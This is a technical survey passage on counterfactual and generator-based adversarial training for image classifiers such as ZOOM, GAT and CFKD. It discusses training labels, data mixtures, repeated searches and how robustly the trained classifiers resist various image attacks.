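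Such cases may be common. Before counterfactual training, Luo and colleagues' classifiers agreed with CelebA's labels on 86% of photographs for perceived age and 74% for big lips. If generated faces are about as difficult, roughly 14% and 26% of the training labels would be wrong before any edit, although some of those disagreements must come from debatable labels in CelebA. The loss is also zero for a useless classifier that gives every face the same answer with complete confidence. ZOOM avoids this by also training on real photographs with human labels.

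One could also label every generated image "fake" or use the class the edit was meant to produce. The table shows whether each label would be right for the woman with glasses.

| Training label | Thicker eyebrows, original prediction right | Thicker eyebrows, original prediction wrong | Glasses removed, original prediction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label of the source image | Right | Right | Wrong |
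| Prediction for the unedited image | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Fake" | Says nothing about glasses | Says nothing about glasses | Says nothing about glasses |
| The class the edit aimed for | Wrong | Right, by luck | Right |

### A separate class for generated images

The "fake" label comes from *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2023). They used about 5,800 photographs of apples, some damaged by worms. A generator learns to add or remove the damage while changing as little of the picture as possible. The classifier trains at the same time as the generator and has three outputs, "undamaged", "damaged" and "fake". Since every generated image gets the label "fake", nobody has to decide whether the edit removed the damage.

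Their best classifier, a hybrid of two network designs, resisted PGD better than the same network with ordinary training. Its clean accuracy barely changed, from 98.0% to 97.9%. Other designs did much worse. The clean accuracy of a ResNet18, a small standard network, fell from 93.2% to 83.6%, mostly because it found only 76% of damaged apples with the new method, compared with 95% after ordinary training.

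Bischof and colleagues also propose the probability of "fake" as a dependable measure of how uncertain a prediction is, but their figures do not support this. Its correlation with the loss was at most 0.10, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation. It rose when they added random noise to the images, but it did not indicate the strength of a PGD attack.

The larger drawback is that the label "fake" gives no information about the apple. The classifier also learns to treat generated images differently from real ones, which is a risk in other methods but the goal here. Any benefit for real photographs has to come indirectly, from features the classifier learns while distinguishing real apples from generated ones.

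### Using the new class

If an edit removes the glasses, the correct label is "no eyeglasses". But a training loop can't relabel every edit that changes the prediction, because faint noise can also change the prediction while the glasses remain. Relabeling those images would train the classifier to give them the wrong label.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, found a more careful way to use the new class. Despite the title, their method differs from ZOOM's procedure of the same name, because its edits aim to change the true class. The search starts from a training example and follows the gradient towards a randomly chosen target class. It supplies two kinds of training data:

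- An early version of the edit, in which no feature has yet changed by more than a small limit, keeps the original label and serves as an ordinary adversarial example.
- A finished edit $x'$, which the classifier assigns to the target class $y^+$, goes into a comparison with a real example $x^+$ of that class.

The comparison adds the following term to the loss, where $M_\theta(x)[y^+]$ is the classifier's raw score for the target class:

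$$M_\theta(x')[y^+] - M_\theta(x^+)[y^+]$$

Lowering this term reduces the score of the edit and raises the score of the real example. A scribble that the classifier takes for a 9 therefore scores lower relative to real 9s. As later edits look more like real 9s, the two effects increasingly cancel out. The finished edit is never labeled outright as the new class.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on four artificial datasets, four tables of census, housing and credit data, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The average distance between finished edits and real examples of the target class fell significantly on seven of the nine datasets, by 6% on MNIST and up to 59% on one artificial dataset. Networks trained with the method also resisted PGD better than conventionally trained ones, and clean accuracy fell noticeably on only one dataset. Each kind of training data improved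 robustness on its own, and using both improved it most.

None of these tests used photographs, and the main comparison was with a simple network with no defence. Searching the latent code of a small generator gave smaller improvements than changing the inputs directly and was more likely to make the edits less realistic, which is discouraging for generator-based methods. Altmeyer and colleagues explain that such edits depend heavily on what the generator has learned, so they reveal less about the classifier.

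### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier that has learned to ignore too much makes the reverse error: its prediction stays the same when the true class has changed. Yeats, Darwin and colleagues looked for this error in classifiers trained with PGD under an $\ell_2$ limit in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024). They took 10,000 training images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. For every image, a diffusion model generated two versions for each of the ten classes, with an added term to keep them close to the original. No classifier guided the generation, so the 200,000 images per dataset were not attacks on any particular network.

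Normally trained classifiers usually recognised the new class. PGD-trained classifiers did very poorly and tended to give the original image's label, more so as the training limit grew. They also lost confidence on unaltered training images that had a close neighbour in another class. On CIFAR-10, the distance to these neighbours accounted for 39% of the variation in confidence. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 93% without adversarial training to 76% at a limit of 1 and 58% at a limit of 2.

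Conflicting labels could explain this. Suppose a 3 and an 8 are 1 apart. With a limit of 0.5, the model is trained to answer "3" for every image within 0.5 of the first and "8" for every image within 0.5 of the second, so the image halfway between them needs both labels. On SVHN, many of the class-changing images were about 1 away from their originals, and training collapsed at limits of 0.5 and above. Yeats and colleagues suspect that these two facts are connected.

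They judged the generated images mainly by whether an ordinary classifier recognised the new class. They also inspected the house-number images by eye and found that the diffusion model had failed on some, so a robust classifier that kept the original label may have been right in those cases. These failures probably explain only part of the effect, because the link with confidence also appears on unaltered images.

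The study covers only norm-bounded training, so it applies to counterfactual training by analogy. But a search without a norm limit can make much larger changes, and if some of them alter the true class, the classifier learns to ignore larger differences. Later results from Altmeyer and colleagues may reflect a similar problem. On the census data, the share of searches that reached the target class fell from 99% to 68% after training, and on one credit dataset it fell from 100% to 72%. They argue that training had blocked easy, unrealistic ways to change the prediction, but it may also have blocked some changes that should work.

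ZOOM's main measure of success, flip resistance, cannot detect this error. Flip resistance is the share of counterfactual images on which a classifier keeps its prediction, so a classifier that predicts "eyeglasses" for every face would score 100%. Testing for the error requires a second set of images in which the edit actually removes the glasses, and a count of how often the prediction changes on those images.

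## The training loop: mixing in real images and repeating the search

In counterfactual training, developers find and label edited images, combine them with other data, update the classifier, and decide when to search again. The full loop has seven steps.

1. Sample starting images, either photographs or images from a generator.
2. Search for edits that fool the classifier with its current weights.
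3. Filter out edits that failed, look unrealistic or probably changed the true label.
4. Attach a training label to each remaining image.
5. Mix the edited images with real, labelled photographs.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the mixture.
7. Go back to step 1 with the updated classifier.

Methods differ most in how much training they do before returning to step 1. PGD training starts a new search for every batch. Other methods generate thousands of images, train on all of them, and then either start another round or stop.

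ZOOM's counterfactual training follows the PGD pattern. Luo and colleagues generate a batch of random faces with StyleGAN, run the attribute search against the classifier's current weights, and label each edited face with the classifier's prediction for the unedited one. Their training formula has no filter, so it includes faces whose edits did not change the prediction. The classifier trains on these faces together with CelebA photographs. This StyleGAN was trained on FFHQ, a separate collection of portraits, so the generated faces differ from the CelebA photographs in more than the edits.

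### Two objectives instead of one

This process is only roughly the min-max game that Luo and colleagues describe, in which the search maximises the change in the prediction and training minimises it. In the min-max problem for pixel noise, the attacker raises the same loss that the classifier lowers. ZOOM's search instead lowers the sum of its flip loss and the structural and CLIP penalties.

The penalties are the smaller departure. They depend on the picture and on CLIP but not on the classifier's weights $\theta$, so both sides could still share one function:

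$$\min_\theta \max_w \Big[L\big(f_\theta(\hat x_w),\, y\big) - P(\hat x_w)\Big]$$

Here $\hat x_w$ is the face edited with attribute weights $w$, $y$ is its training label, and $P$ combines the penalties. Because $P$ does not contain $\theta$, it does not affect the classifier's gradient. But a low training loss no longer rules out very harmful edits, because the search may skip an edit if the penalty for altering the image outweighs the classification loss it adds.

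The flip loss departs further from a true adversarial search, which would maximize the classifier's loss. For the face that the age classifier calls young with 90% probability, the search aims for 10% and avoids overshooting. The classifier's own loss on the edited face is 2.08 at 10% and 4.15 at 1%, so a search that maximized this loss would choose 1% over 10%. For a face that starts at 55%, the search aims for 45%, so the prediction changes little. ZOOM's most instructive images therefore come from faces the classifier was confident about.

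Counterfactual training is a game with two objectives that mostly conflict. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the attack as fixed during an update, but it doesn't apply here because the search doesn't maximise the loss that the update lowers. Robey and colleagues recommend separate objectives even for pixel noise, so having them is not necessarily a defect. Each update still reduces the loss on the images the search found, but ZOOM loses the guarantee that training with a perfect search would reduce the worst-case loss.

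### A classifier with two weights

A very small example shows why the mixture and the repetition matter. Every object has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and in every real image both its shape and its colour equal the label. The classifier computes the probability of the label $+1$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_s\cdot\text{shape}\,+\,w_c\cdot\text{colour})}}$$

and starts with weights $(w_s, w_c) = (1, 2)$, so it relies on colour twice as much as on shape. The attacker can set the colour to anything between $-1$ and $1$ but cannot change the shape, which determines the true label.

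As long as $w_c$ is positive, the most damaging colour is the opposite of the label. The score for the correct class falls from $1+2=3$ to $1-2=-1$, so the classifier gets every attacked image wrong and gives the correct class a probability of 27%. One gradient step on these images, with a learning rate of 1, raises $w_s$ by 0.73 and lowers $w_c$ by the same amount, to about $(1.73, 1.27)$. The classifier now gets the attacked images right, so the next step is smaller and leads to $(2.12, 0.88)$. The table compares four ways of training from the same starting weights.

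| Training images | After 2 steps | After 11 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | (1.09, 2.09) | (1.37, 2.37) | (2.20, 3.20) |
| Attacked images from one search | (2.12, 0.88) | (3.03, −0.03) | (4.15, −1.15) |
| Attacked images from a new search at every step | (2.12, 0.88) | (3.03, −0.03) | (4.7, 0.0) |
| Half real images, half attacked images from one search | (1.70, 1.40) | (2.82, 0.61) | (4.68, 0.10) |

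Training on real images alone strengthens the weights on both shape and colour, because colour perfectly predicts the class in those images. In a fixed set of attacked images, colour also predicts the class perfectly, but in reverse, and after 11 steps the classifier starts to associate each colour with the opposite class. After 100 steps it still classifies real images correctly because its weight on shape is so large. But if the shape is hidden, an object with the colour of class $+1$ gets only a 24% probability of belonging to that class.

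Repeating the search prevents this. Once $w_c$ is slightly negative, the most damaging colour is the one that matches the label, so the attacked images are identical to the real ones. Training on them raises $w_c$ again, from $-0.03$ to $0.02$ at the twelfth step, after which it oscillates around zero in ever smaller steps.

The half-and-half mixture ends up in the same place without a second search. Its average loss is

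$$\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{-(w_s+w_c)}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{-(w_s-w_c)}\big)$$

Replacing $w_c$ with $-w_c$ only swaps the loss's two terms, and the loss is convex, so for any given $w_s$ it is lowest at $w_c=0$. Training reaches that point more slowly than it does with the renewed search, because half of each batch is images the classifier already gets right.

The result of training on a fixed mixture, however, depends on the share of images that are attacked. With $w_s$ held at 3, the best value of $w_c$ is 0.58 if a quarter of the images are attacked and $-0.58$ if three quarters are. Repeating the search corrects the result when too many images are attacked, because the attack changes as soon as $w_c$ becomes negative. It doesn't help when too few are attacked, because $w_c$ stays positive and every new search finds the same attack.

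One search is enough here partly because the classifier has only one shortcut. Suppose the objects also have a texture that matches the label, and each search changes only the attribute with the largest weight. After a search that changes colour, texture still predicts the label perfectly in both halves of the mixture. Training therefore increases the weight on texture, and only another search would reveal this.

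### Recipes for the mixture

Most published ratios are choices that nobody compared with alternatives.

| Method | Training images | When the search runs | Amounts compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | Equal numbers of clean and attacked images | During training | No |
| ZOOM | CelebA photographs and edited faces, ratio not reported | Before each update | No |
| SIA, for robustness | 30,000 attacked photographs | Once | No |
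| SIA, for rare classes | 30,000 photographs and 30,000 attacked ones | Once | No |
| Adversarial prompts, birds | 1,139 photographs and about 52 to 839 generated images | Once | Yes |
| Adversarial prompts, wildlife | 6,000 photographs and 556 or 2,224 generated images | Once | Yes |

Poursaeed and colleagues train GAT's classifier on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. That ratio works in the toy example because the attack exactly reverses the colour. A search through StyleGAN's layers doesn't have this symmetry, so the best ratio for GAT could easily be different.

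For SIA, Luo and colleagues attack the first 30,000 CelebA photographs and fine-tune an already trained eyeglasses classifier for one epoch, or one pass through the attacked images. At the batch size of 128 they used for their classifiers, this is about 235 updates. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The setup resembles the toy example with a fixed attacked set, where the first few steps help and the reversed rule appears only later. Stopping after one pass may therefore be part of why the recipe works, but they did not test longer training.

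They also tried SIA on a training set of 30,000 photographs in which only 1% showed the attribute. They added 30,000 attacked images and, in one version, gave the rare class more weight in the loss. The extra weight raised accuracy by nine points for bangs and made no difference for eyeglasses. Training on a mixture therefore involves choosing at least two ratios, one between real and attacked images and one between the classes, and the better choice can depend on the attribute.

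Yeo and colleagues varied the number of generated images. On Waterbirds, they added 839 generated images to 1,139 photographs, then repeated the experiment with a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth as many. Unguided adversarial prompts did about as well as the plain prompt "nature" with few images but worse with more, probably because the images looked so unlike the test photographs. For wildlife, cutting the generated images from 2,224 to 556 lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points with adversarial prompts, but by 9 points with prompts written by a language model. A small number of images can be enough if they match the classifier's weaknesses. Because these tests changed both the number of generated images and their share of the training data, they do not identify the best ratio for a fixed total.

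Whether training starts from the existing classifier also matters. Yeo and colleagues compared training a wildlife classifier from scratch on the mixture for 100 epochs with fine-tuning only the existing classifier's last layer for 20. The images from their own search worked better with fine-tuning, while those made from the language model's prompts worked better with training from scratch. They had expected something like this, because their search looks for the failures of one particular classifier, and training from scratch discards that classifier.

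AdvProp, which Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the network instead of the ratio of clean to attacked images. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which subtracts each internal channel's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If a channel averages 2 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones, batch normalisation over an equal mixture subtracts 2.5 from both, so neither group is centred on zero. AdvProp gives clean and attacked images separate normalisation layers and shares the other weights between them.

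Poursaeed and colleagues compared methods on photographs of ten kinds of scene. PGD training reached 81.2% clean accuracy and AdvProp 89.4%, with almost the same resistance to PGD attacks. AdvProp's separate normalisation layers may not account for the whole gain, since it also trains on clean images, while standard PGD training uses only attacked ones. GAT reached 89.5% without separate layers, and Poursaeed and colleagues argue that this is because images close to real photographs do not need separate treatment. In counterfactual training, separate layers could even be harmful, because they may make it easier for the classifier to treat generated images differently without changing how it handles photographs.

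### Eight rounds against one

Yeo and colleagues ran the most direct test of repetition, using a network that estimates depth in photographs of rooms. In each round, they searched for adversarial prompts, generated images and fine-tuned the network. They compared eight rounds with one, keeping the total number of prompts and training images the same, so the eight-round version found four prompts per round. They measured the error on photographs with added faults such as blur and fog, and averaged it over all the faults and severity levels.

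The first of the eight rounds brought the largest improvement. Later rounds added less, and the error eventually settled at about the level the single round had reached. Yeo and colleagues therefore used one round in their main experiments.

The later rounds found new failures, but the search needed adjustments. When every prompt had the same number of made-up words, the search became harder with each round. It kept succeeding when the prompts got longer each round, such as one made-up word in the first and eight in the second. The stopping threshold was also looser for the first three rounds than for the rest. Even so, the images seemed much less varied in style than those from the single round.

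They then tested whether fine-tuning the network on images from prompts of one length also helped it on images from other prompts. It usually did better on new prompts of the same length than on longer or shorter ones, so each repair was fairly narrow, and a longer prompt could still produce images that the network got wrong. But repairing these failures one after another did not make the network better on the corrupted photographs than repairing them all at once.

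The single round probably did so well because its prompts were already diverse. They varied in length and came from separate runs with random starting points, so they covered many weaknesses of the original network. This is similar to the half-and-half mixture in the toy example, where one well-chosen set makes a second search unnecessary. A single round of nearly identical attacks would do worse.

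The same experiments help explain why old attacks remain useful. Prompts that Yeo and colleagues had found for a different depth network raised this network's error from 2.55 to 7.17, while prompts found specifically for this network raised it to 7.63. If attacks transfer that well between networks with different designs, they should also transfer between early and late versions of one network, except where training has already fixed the weakness.

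The test covers one network and one task. It keeps the total amount of data fixed, so it measures whether dividing the data into rounds helps, not whether more data would. The search also did not target the corrupted photographs. Repetition might matter more against an attacker who searches again after every repair.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a loop with a stronger filter. A teacher judges whether an edit changed the real evidence for the class or only an irrelevant clue. A classifier that gets the right answers from such a clue is called a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.

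*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier for blond hair. The training data contain few blond men, so the classifier uses male features as evidence against "blond". When the search changes a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier classifies it as "not blond", the result may be a picture of a blond man. The teacher marks this as a false counterfactual because the hair is still blond. The picture is still a counterfactual image in the sense used here, and it is added to the training set with the label "blond".

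If the edit really darkens the hair, the teacher labels it a true counterfactual, and the algorithm as written leaves it out of the training set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that this can be sensible because true counterfactuals usually belong to groups that are already large and would add to the imbalance, while false ones tend to add to groups that are scarce in the data, such as blond men.

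After each round, CFKD retrains the classifier on the enlarged dataset and makes new edits of validation images. The feedback accuracy is the share of these edits that the teacher accepts as true counterfactuals, and CFKD returns to the round where it was highest. Ordinary validation accuracy would be a poor guide, because validation images usually contain the same misleading clue as the training data.

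Bender and colleagues measured average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to the four combinations of class and clue. The table shows four of their tests, each with 1,000 training images and a correlation of 0.96 between class and clue. The middle column shows results for a control that edits images at random with the same diffusion model.

| Task and misleading clue | Original classifier | Random diffusion edits | CFKD |
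|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, a copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images, the hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |

These gains are large, but in most of the experiments the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. The classifier therefore received information that a developer with only the biased data would not have. The results suggest that a targeted search is a good way to pass on a teacher's knowledge, but they do not show that the search can correct a classifier by itself.

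A further test compared different teachers on the square task with a weaker correlation. One round improved the classifier when the teacher was a human, the second network, or a mask marking the relevant pixels. A random teacher, which kept half the edits regardless of their content, reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. The random edits in the table are better evidence for this, because a random teacher also adds many images with wrong labels, and the drop in accuracy mainly shows how harmful those labels are.

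CFKD can run for several rounds, but Bender and colleagues do not report results for each round, so their gains don't show that repetition helps. Later versions tend to repeat the process less. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), Bender and Morik write the algorithm as a single pass through the data and reach 91.9% on the square task, close to the earlier 94.5%. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) also generates, filters and fine-tunes once. The reproducibility study treats further rounds as an option if the classifier still relies on the clue.

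The loop also tends to run out of useful images. Bender and colleagues found that edits meant to produce a smile changed the copyright tag before CFKD and the facial expression afterwards. Edits to the expression are true counterfactuals, so a second round would add few images to the training set. The teacher's mistakes then make up a larger share of the new images. The 2023 paper argues that CFKD tolerates these mistakes about as well as ordinary supervised learning tolerates wrong labels, which seems optimistic for late rounds.

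### Deliberate practice

*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) repeats the search without using any real training images. A text-to-image diffusion model first makes images from class names, and the classifier trains on them until its accuracy on a small set of real validation photographs stops improving. The diffusion model then makes new images that are hard for the current classifier, these join the earlier ones, and training continues until accuracy stalls again.

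An image is hard here if the classifier is uncertain about it. Uncertainty is measured by the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the entropy $H$, and adjusts the image slightly to increase it. This is milder than an attack, since the classifier may be unsure about an image and still classify it correctly.

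The loop needed far fewer images than a fixed dataset did. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, 400,000 images from the loop matched the best result from a fixed set of 3 million. On the full 1,000 classes, 640,000 images from the loop beat a fixed set of 13 million. But the fixed sets contained ordinary generated images, so the two methods differed in both how hard the images were and when they were generated. The comparison does not show how well the same number of hard images would work if the diffusion model made them all at once.

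A smaller experiment suggests that the difficulty of the added images accounts for part of the gain. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained a model on 130,000 ordinary images, then added 130,000 hard ones in a single step and continued training. Making the added images harder improved accuracy up to a point, then reduced it, probably because the hardest images included harmful outliers. Accuracy rose and fell similarly when they instead selected the images the model was most uncertain about from a large ordinary pool.

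They argue for repeating the search because different examples become hard as training proceeds. In their mathematical model, one linear classifier selects the hard examples and another learns from them. As the second learns, it becomes less like the first, and examples that are hard for the first are no longer hard for the second. In the experiments, generated school buses first had odd colours or were grey, and later had unusual shapes and viewpoints, perhaps because the classifier had learned to handle the colour changes. The same thing happens in the toy example with a second shortcut, where a new search finds what the old one missed.

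Training without real photographs greatly reduces accuracy. With up to 9.1 million generated images, the loop produced a classifier that reached 55.1% accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 82.6% for one trained on 1.3 million real images. Choosing generated images better narrows this gap, but it remains large, so it is worth keeping real images in the mixture when they are available.

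### Forgetting and cycling

A classifier forgets when new training undoes an earlier repair. If the next search finds the old failure again, the loop can keep repairing the same failures. In the toy example, a new search at every step causes only tiny swings in the colour weight. If each round instead trains for 100 steps on its own attacked images and then discards them, the weight goes from 2 to $-1.15$ after the first round, to 0.05 after the second and to $-0.30$ after the third. The swings get smaller, but each round partly undoes the previous one.

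Keeping the old images prevents most of this. If the second round trains on both sets in equal numbers, half the objects have the right colour and half the reversed one, so the best colour weight is again zero. CFKD and deliberate practice both add new images to a growing collection, but each older set then makes up a smaller share of it. With 130,000 starting images and two additions of the same size, only a third of each batch comes from the original set.

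Askari-Hemmat and colleagues looked at images that the classifier got wrong when the images were added to the training set. The classifier had made fewer errors on the same images earlier in training. The researchers infer that easy images can become hard as the classifier changes, which would be a form of forgetting. But they selected the images for being misclassified when added, so the error rate at that moment is 100% by construction. Random fluctuations in the predictions would be enough to make it lower at every other time. A fairer test would choose images that the classifier had learned to get right after one round and count how many it still got right several rounds later.

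### The cost of another round

Repeating the search multiplies the time spent on the slowest part of the loop. Bender and Morik timed different methods of making edited images on an A100 graphics card. SCE, the method behind the CFKD results above, makes about one face every 50 seconds, so 1,000 faces take about 14 hours. Their own method, DiDAE, makes 12 per second, so the same number takes less than a minute and a half.

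DiDAE saves time by avoiding gradients through the diffusion model. It converts a photograph into a CLIP vector $z$ and approximates the classifier by a linear score $u\cdot z$. To flip the prediction along a chosen direction $v$, such as one associated with gender, it adds

$$\delta = -\frac{2\,(u\cdot z)}{u\cdot v}\,v$$

which changes the score from $u\cdot z$ to exactly $-u\cdot z$. A diffusion model then draws the picture that belongs to the new vector. After each round, only the linear approximation needs updating.

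DiDAE's faster edits are less reliable than SCE's. Bender and Morik counted how often an edit flipped both the classifier's prediction and that of a second network, trained from scratch to imitate the classifier. Requiring both rules out most flips caused by faint noise. For blond hair, SCE succeeded on 92% of images and DiDAE on 42%. But retraining with SCE closed 23% of the gap to perfect average group accuracy, and retraining with DiDAE closed 20%, so the difference in reliability had little effect on the retrained classifier.

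Guided generation in deliberate practice adds less time, with each image taking 1.82 times as long as an ordinary one. It also used about a fifth of the computation needed to reach similar accuracy by generating a large pool and discarding the easy images. For adversarial prompts, eight rounds need about as much searching as one if the total number of prompts is the same. They take longer to finish because each later round has to wait for the previous fine-tuning, while the searches within a round can all run at once on different machines.

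Human review can take more time than computing. If a person checks 100 edits along each of ten directions for five classifiers, they make 5,000 decisions, and another round requires a new set. Bender and Morik reduce the number by grouping edits that change the same thing and asking for one decision per group, or ten in this example. Later rounds can reuse those decisions because the directions stay the same. But if one direction changes both gender and hair colour, a single wrong decision mislabels a whole group of images.

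## Which attacks the trained classifiers resist

Counterfactual training works very well against the attack used in training. Luo and colleagues trained two classifiers with ZOOM and measured their flip resistance, the share of 10,000 edited faces on which each classifier kept its prediction. The table gives flip resistance for searches of 25 and 100 steps, and clean accuracy on CelebA photographs.

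| Classifier | Measure | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | Flip resistance, 25 steps | 19.54% | 97.36% |
| Perceived age | Flip resistance, 100 steps | 9.04% | 95.65% |
| Perceived age | Clean accuracy | 86.10% | 86.29% |
| Big lips | Flip resistance, 25 steps | 14.12% | 99.19% |
| Big lips | Flip resistance, 100 steps | 5.93% | 88.91% |
| Big lips | Clean accuracy | 74.36% | 75.39% |

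A 100-step search flipped the ordinary age classifier's prediction on 91% of faces, but the trained classifier's on only 4%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, so the trained classifiers still tell photographs apart, though they may have become less sensitive to differences between generated faces.

The result for big lips depends heavily on how long the search runs. The trained classifier changed its prediction on 0.8% of faces after 25 steps and on 11.1% after 100. For perceived age, the share rose only from 2.6% to 4.4%.

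Flip resistance of nearly 100% may be too high. In the small survey of ZOOM's images, 6% to 9% of people's answers about faces were that the true label had changed. If the faces in this test were similar, a perfect classifier would change its prediction on some of them.

### What a fair test needs

The edited faces in this test came from the same StyleGAN as the training images, and the edited attributes were probably the same too. The test evidently used the full list of eight attributes, because the ordinary classifiers' flip resistance after 100 steps is exactly 100% minus the flip rate for that list. Luo and colleagues mention no other list for training.

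A classifier can pass such a test without resisting any other edit. Suppose an age classifier gives a face a score of 2, which means an 88% probability of "young", and each attribute can lower the score by up to 0.5. Changing eight attributes can then lower it to −2 and flip the prediction. If training reduces the effect of each of these eight to 0.05, changing them all can only lower the score to 1.6. But if training doesn't change the effect of other attributes, five of those can still lower the score by 2.5, to −0.5. Flip resistance for this face is therefore 100% when measured with the original eight attributes but zero when measured with the other five.

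Something like this seems to have happened with ZOOM, since its trained classifiers barely resisted UMO's edits. A simple way to measure the problem would be to train on the original five attributes, such as bangs and pale skin, and test on beards, smiles and lipstick.

A fair test also needs a stronger search than the one used in training. For example, the classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks did not resist PGD. Luo and colleagues ran ZOOM for 200 steps on ordinary classifiers but report at most 100 for the trained ones. They do not say whether they ran the search again on the trained classifiers or reused images that had fooled the ordinary ones, which would be an easier test to pass. A stronger test would run a new search against each trained classifier from several starting points and continue until more steps stopped helping.

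A test should also search for images that raise the classifier's loss as far as possible, and check the label separately. ZOOM's search only mirrors the original probability, so training could make the attack milder just by making the classifier less confident.

Some of the test images should come from a generator other than StyleGAN, in case the classifier has learned to treat StyleGAN's images differently from other pictures. The researchers already had a suitable one, AttGAN, but they don't report testing the trained classifiers on its images.

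### Six kinds of training against five attacks

Poursaeed and colleagues tested GAT much more broadly in 2021. They trained classifiers for ten kinds of scene with six different methods and attacked each one in five ways. Besides GAT and PGD, they used three attacks that change an image in other ways:

- A spatial attack moves pixels by small distances, which bends outlines slightly.
- A recolouring attack replaces each colour with a nearby one throughout the image.
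- A perceptual attack limits the change in a neural network's internal responses to the image, instead of the change in its pixels.

The table gives the accuracy of each classifier. The last column averages the four attacks that the classifier did not train on.

| Training | Clean | GAT | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual | Mean on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 42.1% |
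| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% | 13.0% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 7.8% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 14.0% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% | 36.8% |

Two of these averages differ from the published ones. Poursaeed and colleagues report 22.7% for AdvProp, an average that seems to include PGD, the attack AdvProp trains on. They report 36.5% for perceptual training, although its four results average 36.8%.

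Training on one narrow kind of change gives little protection against the others. The classifier trained on spatial attacks resists them 66% of the time, but it resists every other attack less than 6% of the time. GAT and perceptual training are the exceptions. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute GAT's broader resistance to the variety of its images.

GAT's lead over perceptual training is smaller than the averages suggest, because each method's average excludes the attack it trained on, so the two averages cover different attacks. On the three attacks that neither method trained on, GAT averages 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%. GAT also has much higher clean accuracy, but it keeps 52% of that accuracy under these three attacks, while perceptual training keeps 59% of its own. GAT is still the more useful classifier, but much of its advantage comes from making fewer mistakes on ordinary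 images.

GAT's advantage over PGD training is far larger. On the spatial, recolouring and perceptual attacks, GAT averages 43.0% and PGD training 15.3%. PGD training does better against PGD itself, at 56.7% compared with 39.4% for GAT, so it is still the better choice for developers who expect pixel noise.

GAT's 39.4% is surprisingly high for a classifier that never trained on PGD, perhaps because GAT attacks StyleGAN's noise variables, which control fine detail. But Poursaeed and colleagues did not test the classifier with the stronger AutoAttack, so its real resistance to pixel noise could be lower.

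The trained classifier's score of 78.4% against GAT's own attack is hard to interpret. The original classifier scores 0.0% because the search continues until it succeeds. With no limit on the change to the image, the same search would probably fool the trained classifier almost every time, if necessary by turning the bedroom into a kitchen. So either the search must have had a limited number of steps, or the images must have been made to fool the original classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues do not specify which.

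Averages also overstate a defence's strength when the attacker can choose the attack. The share of images on which a classifier withstands all five attacks can't exceed the share on which it withstands the most damaging one. GAT can therefore withstand all five on at most 28.9% of images, perceptual training on at most 18.3%, and each of the other four classifiers on at most 3.5%.

### Clean accuracy and other tasks

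GAT slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images in every task that Poursaeed and colleagues tried. For object detection, they measured average precision, which is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

| Task | Clean, before | Clean, after | GAT's attack, before | GAT's attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of scene | 88.9% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Gender of faces | 95.7% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
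| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| Labelling every pixel | 67.9% | 69.1% | 2.7% | 60.2% |
| Object detection | 39.0% | 40.2% | 2.0% | 33.7% |

A classifier for cars and cats improved from 94.2% to 94.7% on photographs from the collection it trained on, and from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet photographs. Poursaeed and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so any one of these small gains could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain all seven.

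The researchers attribute the gains to realistic images. To check this, they trained classifiers on pixel noise with a small size limit and few search steps, and accuracy on clean images still fell. Stopping the search early is therefore not enough to prevent this drop.

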